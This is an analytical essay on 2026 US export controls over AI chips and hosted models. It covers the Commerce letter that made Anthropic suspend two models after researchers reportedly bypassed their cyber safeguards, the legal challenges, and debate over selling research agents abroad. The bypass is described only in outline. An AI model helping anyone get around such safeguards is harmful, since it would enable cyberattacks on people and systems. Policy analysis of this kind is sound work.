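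Two parts of the diffusion rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster. One is License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which helps companies move controlled items between countries while they develop and make chips. The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, § 734.9(h). Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and this provision lets BIS claim authority over those chips wherever they go. The new controls would be much weaker without it.

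A restriction on weights also survives as a condition on some chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of H200 exports to China. Under this January rule, cloud companies that receive the chips must commit not to transfer weights trained on them, according to the National Law Review.

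### What the November rule controls

The new rule addresses the rental business in Southeast Asia. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center if they know it gives, or will give, companies based in Macau or the D:5 countries access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. The limit applies to the combined access of all such companies at one site, or across sites that share work as a single system. Giving them access to 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, is enough to exceed it.

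The diffusion rule let a company in most countries receive more than twice this amount each year without a license, though the two figures measure different things. The old limit covered shipments to a buyer, whatever the buyer did with the chips, while the new one depends on who uses the chips after delivery. A data center can therefore break the new rule by changing its customers. BIS treats such a change as a transfer that needs a license, even if the operator had no part in importing the hardware. Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

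Exporters must also find out who their customers' customers are. If a data center won't provide enough information about its screening, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers indirect customers. A Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company counts toward the limit. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, which would let a Chinese online retailer keep renting chips to rank what it shows shoppers.

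Separately, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties, but the rule's summary does not include it among the new destinations.

| Transaction | Diffusion rule as written | Since November 19, 2026 |
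|---|---|---|
| A copy of a covered closed model for a Brazilian company | License, with a presumption of denial | No license requirement specific to weights |
| 500 H100s for a Brazilian company's data center | No license, within the yearly limit of about 1,700 | License |
| A research agent that runs in Virginia for a Brazilian company | No license under 4E091 | No license under the new rule |

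Brazil's position has almost reversed. A Brazilian company could once have bought a moderate number of chips freely but would have struggled to get a leading model's weights. It now needs a license for the chips but can buy the weights from a willing developer without a license specific to weights.

It is unclear whether the law allows BIS to go this far. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale questions whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without that act. BIS can reply that it is regulating the chips, which it already had authority over, and that conditions on their use are not new. This argument seems more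 persuasive for new shipments than for chips that a data center bought years ago.

BIS also claims that an older rule already required a license when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data center. Companies that read the older rule differently are now under pressure to report themselves. The new rule is open for comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may still revise it.

Supporters of tighter controls welcomed the change. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would help protect America's lead in AI. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also repeated the administration's commitment to the global adoption of American technology. (An executive order had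 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) The same announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

### Computing power as the limit on automated research

Chip controls limit automated research even when the researchers already have a good model, because the agents and their experiments both need computing power. A Chinese company can download capable open models, so withholding American weights may slow it less than limiting the number of agents it can run. Chips are also easier to count than copies of a file, and BIS can try to control how a foreign data center uses the chips after the sale.

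The limit is very tight for a company that wants to train a leading model. Under the assumptions used earlier for the diffusion rule's threshold, 757 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day, so a Chinese company that rented them all would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations.

But research on AI training also involves many small experiments. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, so the same chips could complete roughly 200 such runs a day. They could instead run 94 copies of a model that needs eight chips, with each copy working on several tasks at once. That would be a useful research program, though probably a small one by the standards of a leading American developer. Small experiments are also easier to divide among unconnected data centers than one large training run, and the rule adds sites together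 only if they are linked, so a company could rent 700 chips from each of several independent operators and perhaps stay within the limit at every site.

The rule does not cover chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them. A research agent that runs in Virginia for a Chinese customer does not count toward the 12,000,000 units, however much computing power it uses. If the developer moved the agent to a data center in Ireland, it might count, since BIS includes chips used by a company that is "providing SI models" to a Chinese one. BIS does not clearly explain how a developer should measure this when thousands of customers share the same chips. Older controls on military and weapons-related uses could still apply in both places.

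The November rule does not restrict research agents for customers elsewhere. Under the new provisions, a French company would not need a license to buy the chips, receive the weights and automate its own AI research, provided that it did not supply too much computing power to Chinese companies. The American developer now mainly decides whether the company gets the weights, and it has commercial reasons to keep them private. BIS can still impose a license requirement on a particular developer by letter.

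## Licensing access to a hosted model, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026, five months before BIS repealed the controls on weights, the Commerce Department used an is-informed letter to restrict hosted access, which the diffusion rule had not covered. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreigner could use its two newest models, even if the weights didn't move. Supporters of this kind of control want the government to decide who may use a particular dangerous model, regardless of who holds the weights.

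### Why access might need a license

Keeping weights in the United States does little to prevent some kinds of misuse. A criminal who wants to break into a bank's computers needs a flaw in the bank's software and a way to exploit it. A hosted model that is good at such work could supply both without the criminal needing the weights. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5, one of the two models in the June letter, finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

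Much of the case for licenses is that they could give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get a strong model. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, argues that it is bad for both groups to get the same model at the same time, because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. With licenses, the government could let hospitals, banks and software companies use the model before everyone else. An administration official gave roughly this reason in June. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the official wanted Anthropic's model locked down until the government had hardened its national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

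A developer can also stage access without a government order. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity and technology companies through Project Glasswing. A legal analysis on Mondaq (2026) describes this release but mistakenly calls the model Mythos 5, the name of the June model. But a developer loses sales while it delays wider release, and it probably knows less than intelligence agencies about who is planning attacks.

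Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay published days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessments show unacceptable risks (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He also asked for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. So Anthropic and the administration disagreed mostly about what evidence and procedure should be required to block a model.

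### The executive order of June 2

The administration had just chosen a voluntary approach. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models".

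The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to these partners, so the public might wait longer. Some summaries instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

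Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating advanced models before release, and as creating substantial new machinery despite its voluntary form.

### The letter and the shutdown

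Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the problem was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. Rozenshtein reports Sacks's account that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused.

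On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, until further notice, to get an individual license before exporting, reexporting or transferring the Mythos or Fable models to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, who, as Rozenshtein points out, might have included some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem.

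Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the Mondaq analysis that describes the April release. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warned customers that they might have their own compliance problems. Suppose an American company's sales software automatically used the newest Claude model, and a French employee in Chicago used it. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running for Americans, the employee might have received a deemed export without knowing that the software was using Fable.

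Export law was also poorly suited to a problem with safeguards. Export controls concern foreign countries and foreign persons, so the letter did not forbid an American criminal from using Fable 5. The shutdown stopped domestic misuse only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign persons. Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship and nationality data, so it might be able to respond to a future letter by blocking only foreign persons, which would leave an American criminal with access.

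### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complied but objected the same night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that Lutnick had given no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. As far as Anthropic could tell, the bypass had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that if every developer had to recall models over such narrow problems, nearly all new releases would stop, because nobody knows how to build perfect safeguards.

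Two weeks later Anthropic published its own tests, in which less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from these results, but the government has not published evidence against them. If the results are correct, the order did very little to keep these capabilities from attackers.

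Officials could reply that a minor bypass suggests a serious one may exist, and that they can't wait for an attack to find out. Anthropic itself expects someone eventually to find a bypass that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, which gives this argument some support. But the same reasoning would justify an order against any powerful model that relies on safeguards, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities.

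Some observers therefore speculated that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply-chain risk in February, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A California federal judge later found that the label was retaliation for public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September, but neither ruling shows why Commerce sent the June letter.

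Some supporters of AI oversight objected too. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* supports earlier attempts at reviewable oversight and considers the June 2 order a step in the right direction, but objects that the administration bypassed that order ten days later and used its fastest and least accountable power.

### How access came back

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. It let organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license, but it did not cover Fable 5. Commerce had assessed the risk of diversion and found the safeguards adequate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the recipients as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The more dangerous version therefore returned first, which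 makes sense if the aim is to give defenders a head start.

The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office within Commerce, examined both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why users worldwide had to lose access while Anthropic improved them.

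Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, provide computing power for the testers' research, and report serious bypasses quickly. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

The government kept a say over who could use Mythos 5 after the license requirement ended. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more American and foreign partners, and in July the model remained limited to approved US institutions, according to the National Law Review.

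OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without any known letter. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. It called this a short-term step toward wider availability within weeks. The National Law Review cites reports that OpenAI also gave the government the right to approve certain customers.

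### The process that exists in December 2026

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August, according to an official cited in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but did not publish it. In September a coalition from the left and right called for its publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left out open-source developers when they previewed the framework. Large companies could therefore plan for rules that smaller competitors had not read.

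The arrangement was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether participating developers could still share models with foreign governments.

The White House accord, a separate voluntary agreement with six large technology companies, mainly covers how they monitor their own models. At a December 3 meeting, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the announced milestones concerns who may use a model.

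Congress has not created a mandatory process either. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists several bipartisan proposals, some of which would let the government suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, under which the government could block a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Commerce would almost certainly have lost under this test if Anthropic's account of the June bypass is accurate. It might have won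 if Sacks's account is the accurate one, but it would have had to show a judge its evidence.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for a standard way to evaluate security risks, with remedies proportionate to the findings. In the June case, a proportionate remedy might have been a deadline for a new classifier, or a temporary block on security-related requests while the model stayed available for other uses.

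For now, a developer that finishes a very capable model can legally decline to show it to the NSA. But it has a strong reason to volunteer, because Commerce could send a letter on the day of release, and the developer has seen how such a letter hurt Anthropic. The prospect of a letter probably affects developers more than the framework's formal terms do.

The test in the June 2 order measures only cyber abilities, so it might miss a research agent that is excellent at designing AI training methods but mediocre at hacking. Commerce's theory in the June letter is potentially much broader. If Commerce can require a license for hosted access to one model, it could try to require one for a Brazilian company's use of the Virginia-based research agent, which the diffusion rule deliberately left uncontrolled.

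### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. One example the section gives of such a control is informing a person that a license is required, which supports the government's position. But agencies are supposed to identify the technology first, through an interagency process with public notice. On June 18, members of the House asked Commerce whether it had done so (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

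The other provision was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, the military intelligence rule described earlier, which concerns only certain countries. The government has a reasonable factual case under this rule. Chinese or Russian military intelligence would want a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computers, and Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported abilities support a finding of risk.

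The letter was too broad, covering every foreigner in the world, whatever they used the models for. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for this, and Just Security notes that Commerce's letters on chip exports usually concerned particular customers. An intelligence officer can open an account from any country under a false name, so a ban on a few countries would be easy to evade. Officials could use this to defend the worldwide ban, but the officer could evade that too by pretending to be American.

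Commerce also has to show that the regulations cover the models. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. The case is easiest to make for the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the best fit for export law. BIS had already listed some weights in ECCN 4E091, which was still formally in force in June. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees.

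### Whether access is an export

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, employs Canadian programmers in Canada. When one of them used Fable 5, the request went to the United States and the answer came back to Canada, but the programmer never saw the weights. Whether Anthropic exported anything depends on what the law treats as the controlled item.

BIS wrote in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website after the June letter. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because the access does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this reasoning to Fable, whose users see neither its weights nor its source code.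 Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* adds that the rules assume a discrete transfer of an identifiable item, while a hosted model is a service that people can call at any time.

The government's most promising argument is that export controls cover some of Fable's answers. Rozenshtein suggests that if Fable tells a foreign user how to build or use controlled software for a cyberattack, the answer itself may be technology under the regulations. The answer has plainly left the country, so Commerce would not need to show that the user received the model. But this argument covers only dangerous answers, and Legion's programmers were presumably asking for help with legal software. *Harvard Law Review* points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not specify any kind of output. To defend a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that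 Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers, which depends on facts about the bypass that the two sides disputed.

Commerce could also point to distillation, which here means extracting a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of requests. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese AI companies do this to its models. If a foreign company can reproduce part of a model this way, access starts to resemble a transfer of technology.

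*Harvard Law Review* answers with an analogy to object code. BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The analogy is weaker for Legion's programmers in Canada, because sending object code abroad counts as an export. Still, distillation takes a very large number of answers, so the risk of it would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on a single programmer.

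The pending Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, is further evidence against the government. Mayer Brown infers that BIS did not already have power over remote access, since otherwise the bill would be unnecessary. This inference is stronger than usual because BIS supported the bill, but it is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt and only one chamber has passed this one. Even if the bill became law, Commerce would have to show that the model was an item subject to the regulations.

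Other powers might not have worked better. The Treasury restricts some cloud services for Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But that law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and *Harvard Law Review* finds no Treasury equivalent of an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish the technical features that make a model dangerous. That would give developers fair warning and probably fix the failure to identify an item, but it would not make remote use an export.

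The argument that ordinary hosted access is not an export seems stronger, at least until Congress changes the law. The argument about dangerous answers could support a narrower order.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*). It claimed that losing Fable 5 threatened its existence because competitors would pull ahead while its programmers went without the model. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that the government could do the same to another developer, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

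The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. Legion therefore had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers, and it claimed the order went beyond what both the 2018 Act and the emergency-powers law allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

Legion dropped its suit after the government lifted the controls, so the court never ruled on these claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026). Anthropic negotiated over the letter rather than suing. Another developer would have the same reason to negotiate, since it would lose customers every day its model was offline and a court may take months to decide. Commerce could therefore use the theory several more times before a judge rules on it.

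### Whether weights are protected speech

American export controls have conflicted with the First Amendment before. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper about it. The State Department, which then controlled exports of encryption, refused permission for both. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district court ruled that the paper and the source code were speech, and that the government could not require a license before Bernstein published them.

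A panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed that the source code was protected speech, because cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other. It expressly did not decide whether object code is protected. The full court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the court ruled. So the opinion has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit also held that encryption source code is protected, in *Junger v. Daley*. In 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

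Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights differ from source code. A programmer can read a short program and understand its author's idea, but even an expert can't read billions of numbers that way. People share weights mainly so that computers can run them, which makes them more like object code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written by people who disagree about whether a California AI safety bill was good policy, argues that the First Amendment objection to the bill is quite weak.

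The opposing argument, in another Lawfare article, is that language models have a claim to be pure speech because they are models of expressive activity. If so, the government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny by proving that a restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Rozenshtein seems more persuasive about the weights as a file, since a file that nobody can read communicates very little.

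But the June letter restricted use of the models, and Rozenshtein's own article supports the challengers on this point. He accepts that a control on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, just as the government could not ban sales of a video game by arguing that its object code isn't speech. He thought this exception would rarely matter because most people used hosted models and didn't need the weights, but the June letter restricted hosted access.

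Commerce could defend the order as an attempt to prevent cyberattacks rather than suppress ideas. But it would probably have to show that the order restricted no more speech than necessary, which would be difficult because the ban also covered using the models to write essays and lawful software. A court would also have to decide how far the government was responsible for Americans' loss of access, since the letter named only foreigners and Anthropic chose to switch off the models for everyone.

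In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. When officials license speech, courts have generally required clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. The June letter set no public standard and no date for a decision. Anthropic's draft bill would come much closer to meeting these requirements, because it defines the harm and requires a judge's order. But under the bill, Commerce would have to assemble its evidence before it could stop anyone from using the model.

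## The argument against selling research agents abroad

The June letter dealt with models that might help foreigners break into computers. The worry about research agents is different. A foreign AI company could use one to build better AI. Someone who worries about this might want American developers to keep such agents in the United States even if they are useless for cyberattacks.

The argument for refusing to sell has five premises:

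1. Research agents speed up AI research.
2. A foreign company that buys access to them gains much of that speed.
3. Progress in AI research compounds, because better AI speeds up the next round of research. A sale therefore costs the seller's country more than the sale of an ordinary product.
4. If American developers refuse to sell, foreign companies will have to do without.
5. The security gained by refusing is worth more than the lost revenue and influence.

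### Earlier arguments about theft and chips

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined the first three premises in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He most feared that China would steal the weights of a model able to do an AI researcher's job, just before such models rapidly accelerated AI progress. China could then automate its own AI research immediately, even if it had been far behind, and the United States would lose its lead.

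A sale of hosted access is easier to reverse than a theft, but it may be more useful to the recipient, because the customer runs the agents on someone else's chips instead of needing enough of its own to run a stolen model. A Chinese company that is short of chips might therefore get more from an account, while it lasted, than from stolen weights.

Amodei made a related argument about chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips. If export controls kept China from getting them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least temporarily. Because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, he thought they might turn this temporary lead into a lasting one, though he said this was unclear.

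The same essay describes improvements that a research agent might find for a customer. Amodei calls them compute multipliers, and they let a developer train an equally good model with less computing power. Developers often find multipliers of about 1.2, less often about 2, and rarely about 10. Suppose an agent finds three multipliers of 1.2 and one of 2 for a foreign company, and the gains are independent. The company could then train as if it had about 3.5 times as many chips (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 2 ≈ 3.5), and it would keep the methods even if the agent's developer closed the company's account.

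Aschenbrenner guessed that chip controls had perhaps tripled the cost of computing power for Chinese developers. If so, the four improvements would more than offset that increase. He thought that American secrets about training methods could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power in the long run, if developers managed to keep them.

Amodei wants American allies to share the lead, and Aschenbrenner worries about authoritarian states, so neither gives much reason to refuse a French or Brazilian company. Someone who wants to refuse all foreign customers also has to argue that methods discovered in France would soon reach China through theft, hiring or resale. That could happen, but Aschenbrenner thought American developers were already leaking secrets, so it isn't obvious that a French company would leak more.

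Amodei also says that he doesn't want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, only to prevent it from gaining military dominance. Refusing to sell any research agent would deny some of those benefits, since even a battery laboratory that does no AI research would lose its agent. The developer could instead sell the agent for work on batteries and drugs and block its use for AI research. But the developer would have to tell these uses apart, which would be hard because much of the daily work in both is programming and data analysis.

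### A toy model of a sale

This example uses imaginary numbers to show how the premises fit together. A developer at speed 1 makes one year of progress in a calendar year. The home country starts half a year of progress ahead of its rival and works at speed 2 with the help of its agents. After a year, its lead is 0.5 plus its own speed minus the rival's speed.

| Case | Home speed | Rival speed | Lead after one year | Time the rival needs to cover the gap |
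|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home refuses, and the rival has no agents | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 18 months |
| Home sells | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | about 7 months |
| Home refuses, and the rival builds its own agents | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 8 months |
| Home sells, and the revenue speeds up its research | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 9 months |

The last column is the lead divided by the rival's speed, which is how long the rival would take to reach the home country's year-end position.

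If the rival has no other source of agents and the revenue makes no difference, a sale shrinks the home country's lead by 0.6 years of progress. This result depends on the first two premises, that agents speed up research and that a buyer gains that speedup. If agents were less useful, or if the buyer lacked the staff and chips to use them well, the rival might make only 1.2 years of progress, and the lead would shrink by 0.2 years.

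The argument assumes that refusing to sell denies the rival the capability, but the rival may build its own agents. In that case, refusing still gives the home country a slightly larger lead (1.0 rather than 0.9), but most of the benefit is gone. Higher revenue from sales tests the final premise. If the revenue raises the home speed to 2.3, selling gives a lead of 1.2, which is smaller than the lead from refusing a rival with no agents (1.5) but larger than the lead from refusing one that can build its own (1.0).

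More generally, refusing to sell gives the home country a larger lead whenever the sale would add more to the rival's speed than the revenue would add to its own. In the table, the revenue adds 0.3 to the home country's speed, while the sale adds 0.6 to the speed of a rival with no agents but only 0.1 to that of a rival that already has decent ones. The decision therefore depends heavily on how good the rival's own agents are, and it may change within a year or two as they improve.

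To test whether gains compound, suppose the home country sells agents for one year and then closes the rival's account. If it had never sold, it would lead by 2.5 at the end of the second year. If the rival falls back to speed 1 once the account closes, the lead is 1.9, so the sale has reduced it by 0.6, the same as after the first year. But if the rival has used the agents to build weaker ones of its own, which keep it at speed 1.3, the lead is only 1.6. The reduction has then grown to 0.9 even though the sales have stopped. If gains compound in this way, the United States can't undo the effect of its sales by ending them.

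The model leaves out a lot, including the purpose of a lead. Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly to give American developers time to make very powerful AI safe. He considers one or two years a reasonable margin for this, and one or two months far too little. By that standard, the difference between 18 months and 7 in the table matters, though 7 months is still much better than the outcome he fears.

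### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence for the first premise comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Anthropic invited it to examine the company's internal data. For about 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied unreleased models' scores and records of training and computing power, and interviewed staff. METR accepts no payment for such work, although the companies it works with give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

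METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025 this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

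Anthropic's faster progress would be weak evidence about research agents if it came from adding computing power more quickly, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it has added about 0.7 to Anthropic's speed. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the addition could be as small as 0.2 or as large as 1.6. The 0.6 that a sale gives the rival in the toy model is near the middle of this range, but the comparison holds only if a customer could use the agents about as well as Anthropic does.

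METR's estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress on other tasks may be slower. The estimate also compares the past year with a period in which progress may have been unusually slow. The index is Anthropic's own version of an index by Epoch AI. METR's researchers disagreed on some points, but they agreed that the rate had probably doubled.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove private information from the report, and METR discloses that the redactions took out most of the evidence it had found most informative. Readers have to trust METR's judgment more than usual, although METR did say where important findings depended on removed material.

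Anthropic's own staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity isn't the same as the whole company's. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

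The staff could be right about parts of their work even if the company is only twice as fast overall. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half as long (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.5). Programmers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has run into it. Claude writes so much code that people can't review it fast enough, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A foreign buyer would have the same problem, perhaps a worse one if it had fewer experienced engineers.

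Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its research is done by AI. It introduced the index in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Anthropic rated its work using Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic put 26 percent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent at AL3 or above. None of the work it measured was at AL5.

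All these figures are self-reported. The index is a prototype with no standard method, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators check the numbers. Even if they are accurate, they measure who does the work rather than how fast it goes. AI could lead a quarter of a company's tasks without speeding up research much if those tasks were not the bottleneck.

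OpenAI is also trying to automate research and gave an update in an early September post, which Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. According to The Indian Express, the company says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028. This is OpenAI's own assessment of its progress toward a goal, not a measured gain in speed.

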